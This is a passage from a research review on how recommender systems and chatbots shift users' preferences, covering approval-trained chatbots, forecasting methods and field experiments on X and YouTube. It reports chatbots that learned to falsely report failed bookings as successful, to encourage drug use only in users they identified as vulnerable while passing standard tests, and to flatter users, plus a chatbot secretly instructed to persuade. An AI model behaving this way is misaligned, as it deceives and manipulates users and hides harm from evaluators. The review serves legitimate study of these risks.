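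Two details weaken the result. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the hardening into the simulation as a rule, inspired by research by Bail and colleagues (2018) on exposure to opposing views. And a simple policy earned about as many clicks by recommending at random for the first ten steps and then recommending only the source that had done best. Tampering therefore gained little over this policy, yet repeated training kept producing it. Their algorithm provably approaches the best possible policy, whereas large platforms use approximate methods that lack this guarantee and might never learn to tamper.

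### Chatbots trained on approval

Approval ratings can reward manipulation within a single reply. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A second language model played the users and supplied the ratings. At first, the chatbot gave almost entirely acceptable advice, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging drug use when users were looking for an excuse. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

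Not everyone rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the drug-advice experiment with only 2% of users open to such advice. The chatbot learned to identify these users from descriptions of their character and gave harmful encouragement only to them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. An assessor who relies on average scores could easily miss the problem.

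These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so a short horizon does not prevent the harm here. It removes the incentive to change a user now to get more clicks later, but an immediate rating can still reward a reply that is bad for the user. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. Filtering the training data was an unreliable remedy. It stopped the false booking reports, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking.

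Evidence on whether the effect persists in newer and larger models is mixed. Williams and colleagues also found it in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, a rough measure of size). In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the settings and trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, most of them from older families. Half the simulated users rewarded harmful or one-sided replies. Larger models exploited these users less when the chatbot acted as a therapist (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when it acted as a general adviser (+0.81) or discussed politics (+0.72).

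Telling the general adviser that it was a therapist removed the link between model size and greater exploitation. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they also detect more easily from a user's style that the user wants validation. Size alone did not protect users, since two models with seven billion parameters and no safety training exploited therapy users about as much as the smallest chatbots did. Eshuijs and colleagues leave open what happens in the largest current models.

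Ordinary chatbots may learn most of their flattery before they are trained for approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three small open models through every stage of training and scored each stage on three sycophancy tests. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after learning from preferences between answers. That later stage increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Removing the approval signal from the training of such models would therefore leave most of their sycophancy in place.

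*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) compared how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The more agreeable answer led by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in three datasets, and much of the extra agreement was appropriate because the user was right. The most relevant exception comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on replies. When a user there made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points. In a dataset from annotators in five countries, the less agreeable answer led by 2.3 points in such cases. The datasets differ in several respects, but the contrast is a reason to be warier of users' votes than of annotators' judgements.

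Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect that involves no training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. A chatbot with a memory feature may therefore flatter people because of what it has stored about them, and retraining it on different ratings may not help.

### Simulated users and real ones

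The studies of tampering and targeted manipulation share a weakness, because their designers decided how users would respond. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, readers harden because the program makes them. In one of Williams and colleagues' settings, which they call unrealistic, users who follow harmful advice enjoy the result and then give the chatbot better ratings. Such experiments show what training produces if people respond in a certain way, but not whether they do. Williams and colleagues reply that a small vulnerable minority would be enough. This assumption is much weaker and is plausible, but it still needs evidence from real users.

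Some of that evidence comes from real people evaluating answers in low-stakes settings. Wen and colleagues (2024), cited by Williams and colleagues, found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions.

Platforms have also deployed recommenders that optimise over longer horizons. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a test on a video service with 40 million users, in which reinforcement learning replaced a policy that optimised only one step ahead. Users watched 8.85% more videos, and watches of at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that a long-horizon method raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021% on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test on Pinterest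 with about 12 million users in each group. Ranking items partly by whether people would return to them later increased clicks on revisited items by 0.95 to 1.42%.

These tests show that some real feeds are optimised for later engagement, but they don't establish that the systems changed what people wanted. Watches and return visits would also rise if a system had only become better at learning existing tastes.

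The best-known case involving approval ratings is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. The new version, which reached all users on 25 April 2025, flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company launched it because users in a small trial liked it.

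The episode is good evidence that approval can push a deployed chatbot in a harmful direction. It doesn't isolate the cause, because OpenAI had made several changes at once and believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The episode also didn't involve the selective targeting that Williams and colleagues found in simulation.

OpenAI first responded, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether that helps depends on how a company measures satisfaction. Asking people some months later whether the advice was good would correct for replies that please only at first, but counting how many still use the product would reward anything that keeps them using it, including dependence.

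Meta has described chatbots that it does train for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 successive versions of the models behind user-made AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Meta also used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up to help select training examples. In week-long trials, seven of the eight versions launched to the public increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of its depth. Over the series, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%.

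Version 12 scored very well with a model that predicted users' preferences, but engagement among actual users fell. Meta caught the mistake in the live trial because it was tracking engagement. A change that harmed users while raising engagement would have passed the same trial.

### Target, horizon and retraining

The operator's answers to three questions can distinguish most of these causes. First, what is the training target? The answer should list every signal and its weight, because even a minor one, like the ratings in the GPT-4o update, can change the system's behaviour. Second, over what horizon does the system count rewards? The answer should include the length of the trials used to decide which version to keep. Third, how often does the company retrain the system, and on whose behaviour? It is also useful to ask how soon a click affects the same user's feed, since many recommenders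 use recent clicks as an input between retrainings.

| Cause | Training target | Horizon | Retraining | A way to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice architecture | Any | Any | Not needed | Restore the old screen and see whether behaviour returns |
| Feedback loop | Next click or watch | One step | Effect grows as new clicks come in | Fill part of the feed at random and compare click rates by topic |
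| Long-horizon optimisation | Later visits or total engagement | Many steps, or long selection trials | Effect can continue without it | Look for unpopular items that come early and raise clicks later |
| User approval | Ratings or votes | One reply is enough | Effect grows with each round of ratings | Train one version without the ratings and compare |
| Stored user profile | Any | Any | Not needed | Ask the same question with and without the profile |

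Several rows may apply to one product. The old screen and the missing profile are sensible checks to start with, because neither needs a new training run.

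## Forecasting preference shifts before a system is launched

Restoring an old screen or filling part of a feed at random works only once a system has users. Before launch, an assessor has an untested new ranking policy and records of what people chose under the old one. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to forecast from these how the new policy will change people's preferences. A model learns from past choices how preferences respond to what people see, then simulates the same users under the new policy. The assessor measures how much the simulated preferences differ from a baseline.

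### From old choices to future tastes

The method represents every item and every preference as a list of numbers. If an app has only boxing and gardening videos, a boxing video can be (1, 0) and a gardening video (0, 1). A user with the preference (0.9, 0.1) much prefers boxing. The method calculates a video's value to this user by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A boxing video has a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and a gardening video has a value of 0.1. Carroll and colleagues call this value "engagement", but unlike the engagement that platforms measure, it cannot be observed.

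The forecast then takes four steps.

1. Collect the slates that the old policy showed (a slate is the list of items on offer at one moment) and the item that each user picked from each slate.
2. Assume a choice model, which is a rule that turns preferences into probabilities of picking each item. Carroll and colleagues use a standard one, the conditional logit, in which the probability of picking an item is proportional to e^(β × value). The number β sets how consistently people pick what they value most. Offered one video of each kind, the user above picks boxing 69% of the time if β is 1 and 96% of the time if β is 4.
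3. Train a neural network to read a user's history and estimate their next preferences. Nobody knows the true preferences, so the training runs each estimate through the choice model and adjusts the network until the picks that users really made come out as likely.
4. Simulate the future. The new policy produces a slate, the program draws a pick from the predicted probabilities, and both join the user's history before the next round. Averaging many such runs gives the forecast.

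Unlike Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, this method doesn't need a hand-written rule for how tastes change, because the network learns this from the histories. The assessor has to assume only the choice model.

The old policy has already shaped existing users' preferences. If last year's feed pushed someone to an extreme, a forecast that starts from their current preferences may show little further change and make a similar new policy look harmless. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate a user's initial preferences from their later choices, and a third to predict how those preferences would have changed under the new policy. In their tests, these counterfactual forecasts were somewhat less accurate than the forward ones.

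### Choosing a baseline and calculating the distance

Tastes also change without a recommender, so a forecast of change is not in itself a reason to worry. Carroll and colleagues compare the forecast with "safe shifts", changes that the assessor is willing to accept as a baseline. One candidate, which they call very crude, is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the "natural" shift, the change that would occur if a recommender picked items at random. Ideally, the baseline would be the shift of a user who could see and weigh all the content there is. No such user exists, but a random recommender at least cannot steer users, though it may not be a morally sound baseline. The assessor computes the natural shift by running the fourth step again with a random policy.

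The distance between the two sets of preferences is:

D = sum over time of (expected engagement under induced preferences − expected engagement under safe preferences)

Both terms use the items the user picks under the new policy. Suppose the user picks a boxing video (1, 0), the policy has induced the preference (0.9, 0.1), and the safe preference is (0.5, 0.5). The video is worth 0.9 by the induced preference and 0.5 by the safe one, so this step adds 0.4 to D. Ten such steps give D = 4. A large D means the user values what the feed offers largely because the feed has changed the user's preferences.

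Unlike an ordinary distance, D depends on which videos the user picks as well as on how far the user's taste shifts. A gardening video would add 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so seven boxing videos and three gardening videos give only 1.6, although the user's taste has shifted just as far. D can even be zero despite a shift, as it would be if the user's liking for gardening rose from 0.5 to 0.9 while they picked only boxing videos. An assessor should therefore report the forecast preferences as well as D.

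A company can also use D as a penalty when it trains the policy, by subtracting a third of D for each of the two baselines from the engagement score. The result is the average of three scores, which value the user's picks by the induced, initial and natural preferences. The policy cannot alter the initial or natural preferences, so it gains less from changing the user. Carroll and colleagues weighted the three scores equally in this way.

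### Results with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues simulated every user in the experiment because they needed to know the true preferences to check the forecasts. They represented preferences as directions on a circle and started the users near 130 degrees. Users whose preferences reached 80 or 270 degrees chose more consistently, which let a recommender get more engagement from them, especially at 270. Users also drifted towards preferences that suited the feed, under a rule adapted from an economic model by Bernheim and colleagues (2021). As Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, the simulation was therefore designed so that a recommender could gain engagement by changing users' preferences.

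Under the random recommender, tastes drifted mostly towards 80 degrees. A reinforcement-learning policy optimised for long-run engagement drove them to the opposite point of attraction, at 270 degrees. A myopic policy optimised only for the next pick pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly. The table gives average engagement per simulated user, summed over time and valued by each set of preferences. Rounding explains small differences in the sums.

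| Policy | By induced preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The reinforcement-learning policy's sum was 35% worse than the myopic policy's, which was 40% worse than the penalised policy's. These percentages compare sums, but subtracting one column from another also gives D. When measured against natural preferences, D is 8.58 for the reinforcement-learning policy, 3.70 for the myopic policy and 0.71 for the penalised policy.

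The penalised policy ranks first partly because it was trained to maximise the same sum used for the ranking. It also lost some engagement. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but the policy's engagement score of 5.28 is 30% below that of reinforcement learning without the penalty. It is only 8% below the myopic policy's score, so the size of the loss depends on which system the company would otherwise launch.

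The figures in the table rely on the true rules by which the simulated users changed, which an assessor would not have. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the training and scoring with the learned network, and the penalised policy still scored much higher. The network's estimate of the sum was nearly right for the penalised policy (15.15 against a true value of 15.52) but far too high for the unpenalised one (7.17 against 3.36). For the unpenalised policy, its estimates also imply a D of 5.0 against natural preferences, when the true value was 8.2. In this test, the forecast ranked the policies correctly but understated the shift caused by the worse one, which is more dangerous than overstating it.

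### What breaks the forecast

A wrong choice model can change D even when the clicks stay the same. Suppose a user who used to split their picks evenly between boxing and gardening now picks boxing 69% of the time. If β is 1, those picks imply a new preference of (0.9, 0.1), and ten boxing videos give D = 4. If β is 4, the same picks imply a preference of (0.6, 0.4), and D is 1.

When Carroll and colleagues used a choice model with the wrong values of β, the estimates of preferences remained close to the best achievable, though larger errors made them less accurate. Worse choice models also predicted held-out picks less well, so an assessor can compare several models and keep the one that predicts best. This check is easier in their simulation because all preferences there are equally strong. If strength can vary, a strong taste with careless choosing leads to the same predicted picks as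 a mild taste with careful choosing. Their simulated users also had to pick something from every slate, whereas real users can close the app. Adding a "nothing" option to each slate would fix that.

The forecast also depends on how users respond to being steered. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a user with an opinion of −1 who keeps receiving content at +1. Users who keep clicking at the same rate drift furthest, while those who cut back their clicking return to their original opinion. An assessor who assumes passive users will therefore forecast more drift than one who assumes that users push back. A network could learn such reactions from the logs only if the old policy provoked them.

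A forecast becomes unreliable when the new policy creates histories unlike those in the data. Carroll and colleagues made their test fairly easy in this respect. Half of their training histories came from a policy that showed the random recommender's slate 80% of the time, and the other half from one that chose at random among narrower slates. A real platform's logs come largely from policies designed to increase engagement. They may contain nobody who watched fifty boxing videos in a row. They may also contain nobody who used a random feed, which would make the natural baseline uncertain too. An assessor can check whether each simulated history has a close match in the real data and stop the forecast where it has none.

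Simulating a fixed policy can also mislead, because the deployed policy will change when the system retrains. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, attribute the lasting effects of a temporary campaign on a video platform to this kind of retraining.

More data would help with unfamiliar policies, but it cannot solve the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) identified in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function fits that behaviour when paired with the right planner. The proof is to choose a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the person wants.

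Armstrong and Mindermann show that favouring simple explanations of a person's behaviour does not help identify what the person wants. Reversing both the wants and the planner, which turns wants into actions, gives an explanation of about the same complexity. For example, someone who competently pursues a goal behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and is perfectly incompetent at getting it. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as one in which the person wants nothing and acts as they do regardless.

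The reversal also works in the choice model. Changing the preference from (0.9, 0.1) to (−0.9, −0.1) and β from 1 to −1 leaves the probability of every pick the same, so no test on held-out picks can distinguish the two versions. But if the safe preference is reversed too, each boxing video adds −0.9 − (−0.5) = −0.4 to D, and ten of them add −4 instead of 4.

A prior judgement about how people choose, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, rules out the idea that users reliably choose what they dislike. Nobody disputes that judgement, but people can reasonably disagree about less extreme cases, such as whether a click at two in the morning shows as much liking as a click at noon. An assessor should state the assumption and rerun the forecast with a rival one, perhaps giving late clicks less weight. If the ranking of the policies changes, the data alone do not determine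 the ranking. Stated preferences add evidence, although even the order of the questions can affect the answers.

### One person's variety and everyone's

Some simulations forecast only what people consume, which avoids the need to model hidden preferences. Researchers often use them to test whether recommenders narrow people's choices, and the answer can differ between one person and the whole market. Suppose three people buy ten drinks each, one only tea, one only coffee and one only cocoa. A recommender persuades the tea and cocoa drinkers to spend half their purchases on coffee. Those two people now buy a wider variety of drinks, but coffee's share of all sales has risen from a third to two thirds.

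*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found much the same pattern in a simulation based on the purchases of 2,191 Amazon customers. For each purchase, a simulated customer either took an item from a list of 20 recommendations or chose without help. The adoption rate is the share of purchases taken from the list. The recommender retrained every month for two simulated years.

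The team measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a few items take almost all sales. As adoption rose from zero to full, the average coefficient for an individual's purchases fell by 11 to 35%, depending on the algorithm, so individuals spread their purchases more evenly. This change came mainly from medium and heavy buyers. For most algorithms, the coefficient for the whole market rose. Customers' purchases became up to 110% more similar to one another under LightGCN, but 33% less similar under NeuMF, the most accurate algorithm. Barlacchi and colleagues note that the rise in individual variety and fall in collective variety agree with a field experiment on real shoppers by Lee and Hosanagar (2018).

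The team's next paper, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), added listening records from the music site Last.fm and followed the simulation month by month. Individual consumption became less even over time at every adoption rate. The paper concludes that the gain in individual variety is illusory.

Recommendations cannot be the whole cause of the decline, because the adoption rates in the study include zero, at which nobody follows a recommendation. The rule for unaided choices may be responsible. It draws 40% of the items a user considers from their own most frequent past choices, 40% from the most popular items overall and 20% from unfamiliar ones. To isolate the recommender's effect, an assessor should compare different adoption rates at the same date. In that comparison, individual consumption on Last.fm is clearly more even at higher adoption rates.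 On Amazon the difference is small, and for some algorithms consumption is slightly less even at intermediate adoption rates.

The individual coefficient can also mislead because it covers only items the person has already consumed. Someone who has bought two products five times each scores 0. If they then try a third product once, the score rises to 0.24, which counts as a loss of variety. An assessor also needs the number of different products, which rises from two to three.

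How concentrated the whole market becomes depends on the algorithm and on what people are consuming. With the SpectralCF algorithm, the Gini coefficient for all Amazon purchases rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. On Last.fm, the same algorithm hardly changed how listening was distributed across the catalogue. Individuals spread their plays more evenly, but mostly among music they already knew. ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to a user's past choices, sent more demand to niche items in both datasets. Barlacchi and colleagues link the milder effects on Last.fm to its sparser data, which cover 366 listeners and 9,254 artists, compared with 1,021 customers and 1,448 items for Amazon.

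These simulations omit prices and brand loyalty, which could weaken the effect of recommending a bestseller. The 2025 study also did not establish how retraining frequency affects the results. A company using such a forecast should run it with its own algorithm, catalogue and retraining schedule, and vary the rule for unaided choices to see whether the result changes.

### Forecasts checked against real users

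The closest tests on real people check forecasts of clicks and visits, which a platform can observe, not preferences. In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) took two ranking policies that a large Asian shopping platform had already compared in an A/B test, where different groups of real shoppers get different versions. They ran both policies on 10,000 simulated shoppers, using eight simulators built on language models, and compared the simulated difference in click-through rate with the real one.

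| Simulator | Simulated effect as a multiple of the real effect |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, without special training | 0.004 |
| AlignUSER | 0.020 |
| Shop-R1 | 0.162 |
| Customer-R1 | 0.191 |
| STA | 0.297 |
| OPTD, the team's own method | 0.713 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 1.576 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2.154 |

The forecasts ranged from almost no effect on the click-through rate to more than twice the real effect. All eight got the direction right, but this is weak evidence because the test covered only one pair of policies. The most accurate simulator had the advantage of training on shopping records from the same platform. The two GPT-6 models overestimated the effect, so a more capable general model does not necessarily produce a better forecast.

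Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, used more comparisons but a looser standard. They simulated 55 past A/B tests on a food recommendation platform and checked whether the simulated numbers of page visits ranked in a similar order to the real ones. Their simulator, ContextSim, did better than the three others they tried. They also used it to choose settings for a live recommender. With those settings, users viewed an average of 58.9% of items, compared with 52.1% with the original settings and 53.5% with settings chosen by a conventional accuracy score.

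A simulator can rank effects correctly and still get their sizes wrong. One that predicted 2% of every real effect would put all 55 tests in perfect order. The same team had used this kind of ranking check for *AlignUSER* (2026), the simulator that reproduced just 2% of the real effect in the shopping test, although Zhao and colleagues ran it on a small language model, which may have weakened it. Rank correlation may be enough for choosing between two designs, but not for deciding whether a forecast harm is large enough to stop a launch.

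Real data could also improve the natural baseline. For *KuaiRand* (2022), researchers inserted randomly chosen videos into ordinary feeds on the Chinese app Kuaishou for two weeks, without users knowing, and recorded 12 kinds of response. An assessor can use such data to test a choice model on videos that no policy had selected for the user. The data do not cover how tastes develop under a fully random feed, because the rest of each feed stayed personalised.

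A direct test of a preference forecast would need surveys as well as logs. Before a launch, the company would survey a sample of users about what they like and want to see, and file its forecast with someone outside the product team. It would keep some of those users on the old policy and move the rest to the new one. Some months later, it would repeat the survey and compare the difference between the two groups with the forecast.

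## Running experiments on real users

To learn what a feed does to people, a researcher has to compare its users with similar people who don't use it. People who choose different feeds are rarely similar. On X in 2023, people who had chosen the chronological feed (posts from the accounts they follow, newest first) were older than people on the algorithmic feed, and more likely to have a college education and to use X for hard news. Any of these differences could also explain a difference in their politics. Random assignment solves this problem by letting chance decide who gets which feed, so that with enough people the groups are alike on average before the experiment starts.

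*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, run without X's cooperation. Its design involves most of the choices an assessor faces, and one of them changed the result.

### Four groups on X

The team recruited active American users of X through the survey company YouGov in July 2023. At that point, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed, X's default, which reorders posts and adds some from accounts the user doesn't follow. The other 24% used the chronological feed. The team then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, regardless of which one they had used before. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on the assigned feed and answering a second survey, which 4,965 people completed.

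| Feed before | Assigned feed | People |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 626 |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 580 |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 1,918 |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 1,841 |

The effect of switching the algorithm on is the difference in outcomes between the 580 people who moved to it and the 626 who stayed on the chronological feed. The effect of switching it off is the difference between the 1,841 who left the algorithm and the 1,918 who kept it. The next table gives both effects, with 95% confidence intervals for switching on. None of the effects of switching off is clearly different from zero.

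| Outcome after seven weeks | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 points (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 points |
| View that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | +5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 point |
| Anti-Zelensky views | +7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 points |
| Following any conservative account | +3.7 points (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 points |
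| Combined index of political attitudes | +0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 standard deviations |

The combined index is the best single figure because a survey with many questions will usually show a few differences by chance, and an index replaces the separate tests with one. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the median opinion to about the 55th percentile. The estimate is based on only about 1,200 people, so the true shift could be a third as large.

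People adopted some Republican priorities, but their partisanship did not change in either comparison, and neither did their affective polarization (hostility towards the other party compared with warmth towards one's own). The shift in priorities seemed to come mainly from Republicans and Independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

A simpler design would have compared everyone assigned to the algorithmic feed with everyone assigned to the chronological one. Three quarters of the sample would have shown almost no effect, so the difference in the combined index would have been about 0.02 standard deviations. The team would probably have concluded that the algorithm had no political effect.

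### Why switching off changed nothing

Suppose a user follows 40 accounts, four of which belong to conservative activists. The algorithmic feed shows the user posts by other activists, and the user follows six of them. Activists now make up 10 of 46 accounts, or 22% instead of 10%, and their posts will stay in the feed if the user goes back to chronological order. If an experiment begins at this point and moves half of such users to the chronological feed, the two halves will differ little, because users in both still follow the activists the algorithm showed them. The experiment will miss this effect of the algorithm because it happened before the experiment began.

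The X data fit this account. Some participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Activists wrote 27% of the posts in the algorithmic feeds and 22% in the chronological feeds, while news organisations wrote 11% and 27% respectively. People moved to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal ones. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their unused chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. That comparison uses only the participants who ran the extension at the end, 599 people across all four groups.

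Nature Asia's press summary, *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes*, describes the effects as persisting after users return to a chronological feed. This is an inference from combining two groups, people who were new to the algorithmic feed that summer and people who had used it all along. The experiment did not switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same people and then ask about their opinions.

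These people may differ in ways that matter. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the sample so that the two sets matched in age, education and other recorded traits, and the asymmetry remained. They could not rule out that it came from unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control that leads people both to choose a chronological feed and to react differently to an algorithmic one. The chronological users had also left the default, so many had presumably seen the algorithmic feed before. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the researcher Celia Díaz Catalán points out that the experiment gives no information about someone new to the platform.

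Even so, the asymmetry changes how to read an earlier result. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of algorithmic ones. This changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes or polarization (Guess et al., 2023). Companion studies of reshared posts and like-minded sources found no effect on opinions either. According to Belén Laspra, a philosopher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, the provisional conclusion was that feed algorithms had no measurable direct political impact.

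Removing the algorithm from people who had long used it did not change their views during the study, but the algorithm may have changed those views before the study began. The X experiment doesn't show that Meta's feeds had shifted anyone's opinions, because the platforms differ in their content and their owners' aims.

Experiments in which people leave a platform provide a little more evidence, because they also stop seeing posts from all the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In another, leaving Facebook before the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

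### Attitudes and preferences

The X experiment measured attitudes, which are people's evaluations of policies, politicians and events. Some of these, such as dislike of Zelensky, count as preferences under Franklin and colleagues' broad definition, which includes dislikes. Others, such as the view that the Trump investigations undermine democracy, are partly beliefs about how things are. The survey had no question about whether people had come to enjoy different posts, the kind of shift Carroll and colleagues try to forecast.

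Following an activist may reveal a preference for activist content, but that preference need not be new, because people can follow only accounts they have come across. Someone who would always have enjoyed an activist's posts may follow the account as soon as the algorithm shows it.

To separate new tastes from new opportunities, researchers could show all participants the same posts before and after the seven weeks and ask which they want to see more often. If people on the algorithmic feed came to rate activist posts more highly than the comparison group did, their tastes would have changed. Until someone does this, an assessor should cite the X result as a shift in political attitudes and in whom people follow.

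### Re-ranking a feed with a browser extension

Researchers can also edit a feed instead of switching it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the details. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed, and a language model checked every political post for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for partisan violence. In one experiment the extension moved posts with at least four of these signs far down the feed, and in the other it inserted more such posts. The control groups had the same extension and the same three-second delay when opening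 the feed, but their feeds kept the original order.

The experiments lasted ten days, and the extension did not change any feeds for the first three, to establish a baseline. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Cutting exposure to hostile posts by 91% raised ratings by 2.11 points relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and increasing exposure by 23% lowered them by 2.48 points (0.17 to 4.79). About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

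In this experiment, affective polarization changed within a week, although seven weeks of X's own algorithm had left it unchanged. The results are compatible because the extension targeted the most hostile posts, while X's algorithm changes the whole mix of posts, including entertainment. Switching users between a platform's own feeds tests the ranking policy people already use, whereas re-ranking posts with an extension tests one the platform could adopt.

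### What people watch and what they think

Two sets of experiments on YouTube recommendations changed behaviour much more than opinion. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of the site and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video the site offered four more, either two from each side of the debate or three from the same side as the video just watched. With the slanted recommendations, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives chose them 12 points less often.

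Opinions on the two policies hardly moved. The largest clear effect of slanted recommendations was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. These experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, so they would probably have detected a large immediate effect. In the fourth experiment, videos that grew steadily more extreme changed opinions no more than videos that stayed at one level. But sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from months or years of viewing.

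Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, ran a four-week experiment on people's own YouTube accounts. During the second and third weeks, an extension played a news video in a background tab every ten minutes while the browser was open, so that YouTube's recommender would register an interest in news. News rose from 4.5% of the videos people watched in the first week to 18.7% during the intervention, then fell to 8.7% in the week after. In the control group it stayed at around 4%. A survey at the end of the third week found no effect on political attitudes or beliefs.

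The fourth week's data are valuable because few experiments keep recording after the intervention stops. The behaviour partly persisted, but this doesn't show that users had come to like news more. News still made up 19% of their recommendations that week, so they may simply have clicked on what YouTube offered.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

A chatbot can also argue with its users directly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and let registered voters get used to it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, but only briefly and where the subject came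 up naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end, each person in one of those two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069), while one open conversation moved it by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41). Measured as support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the change was 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) after the covert persuasion and 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) after the open conversation.

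Much of the gap arises because the covert message rarely came up. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject. After five weeks only a third had encountered it, so the team added suggested topics and an economics story to the service for all three groups, which kept the comparison fair.

Velez and colleagues then estimated the effect on people who heard the argument. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only those who heard the argument, the effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

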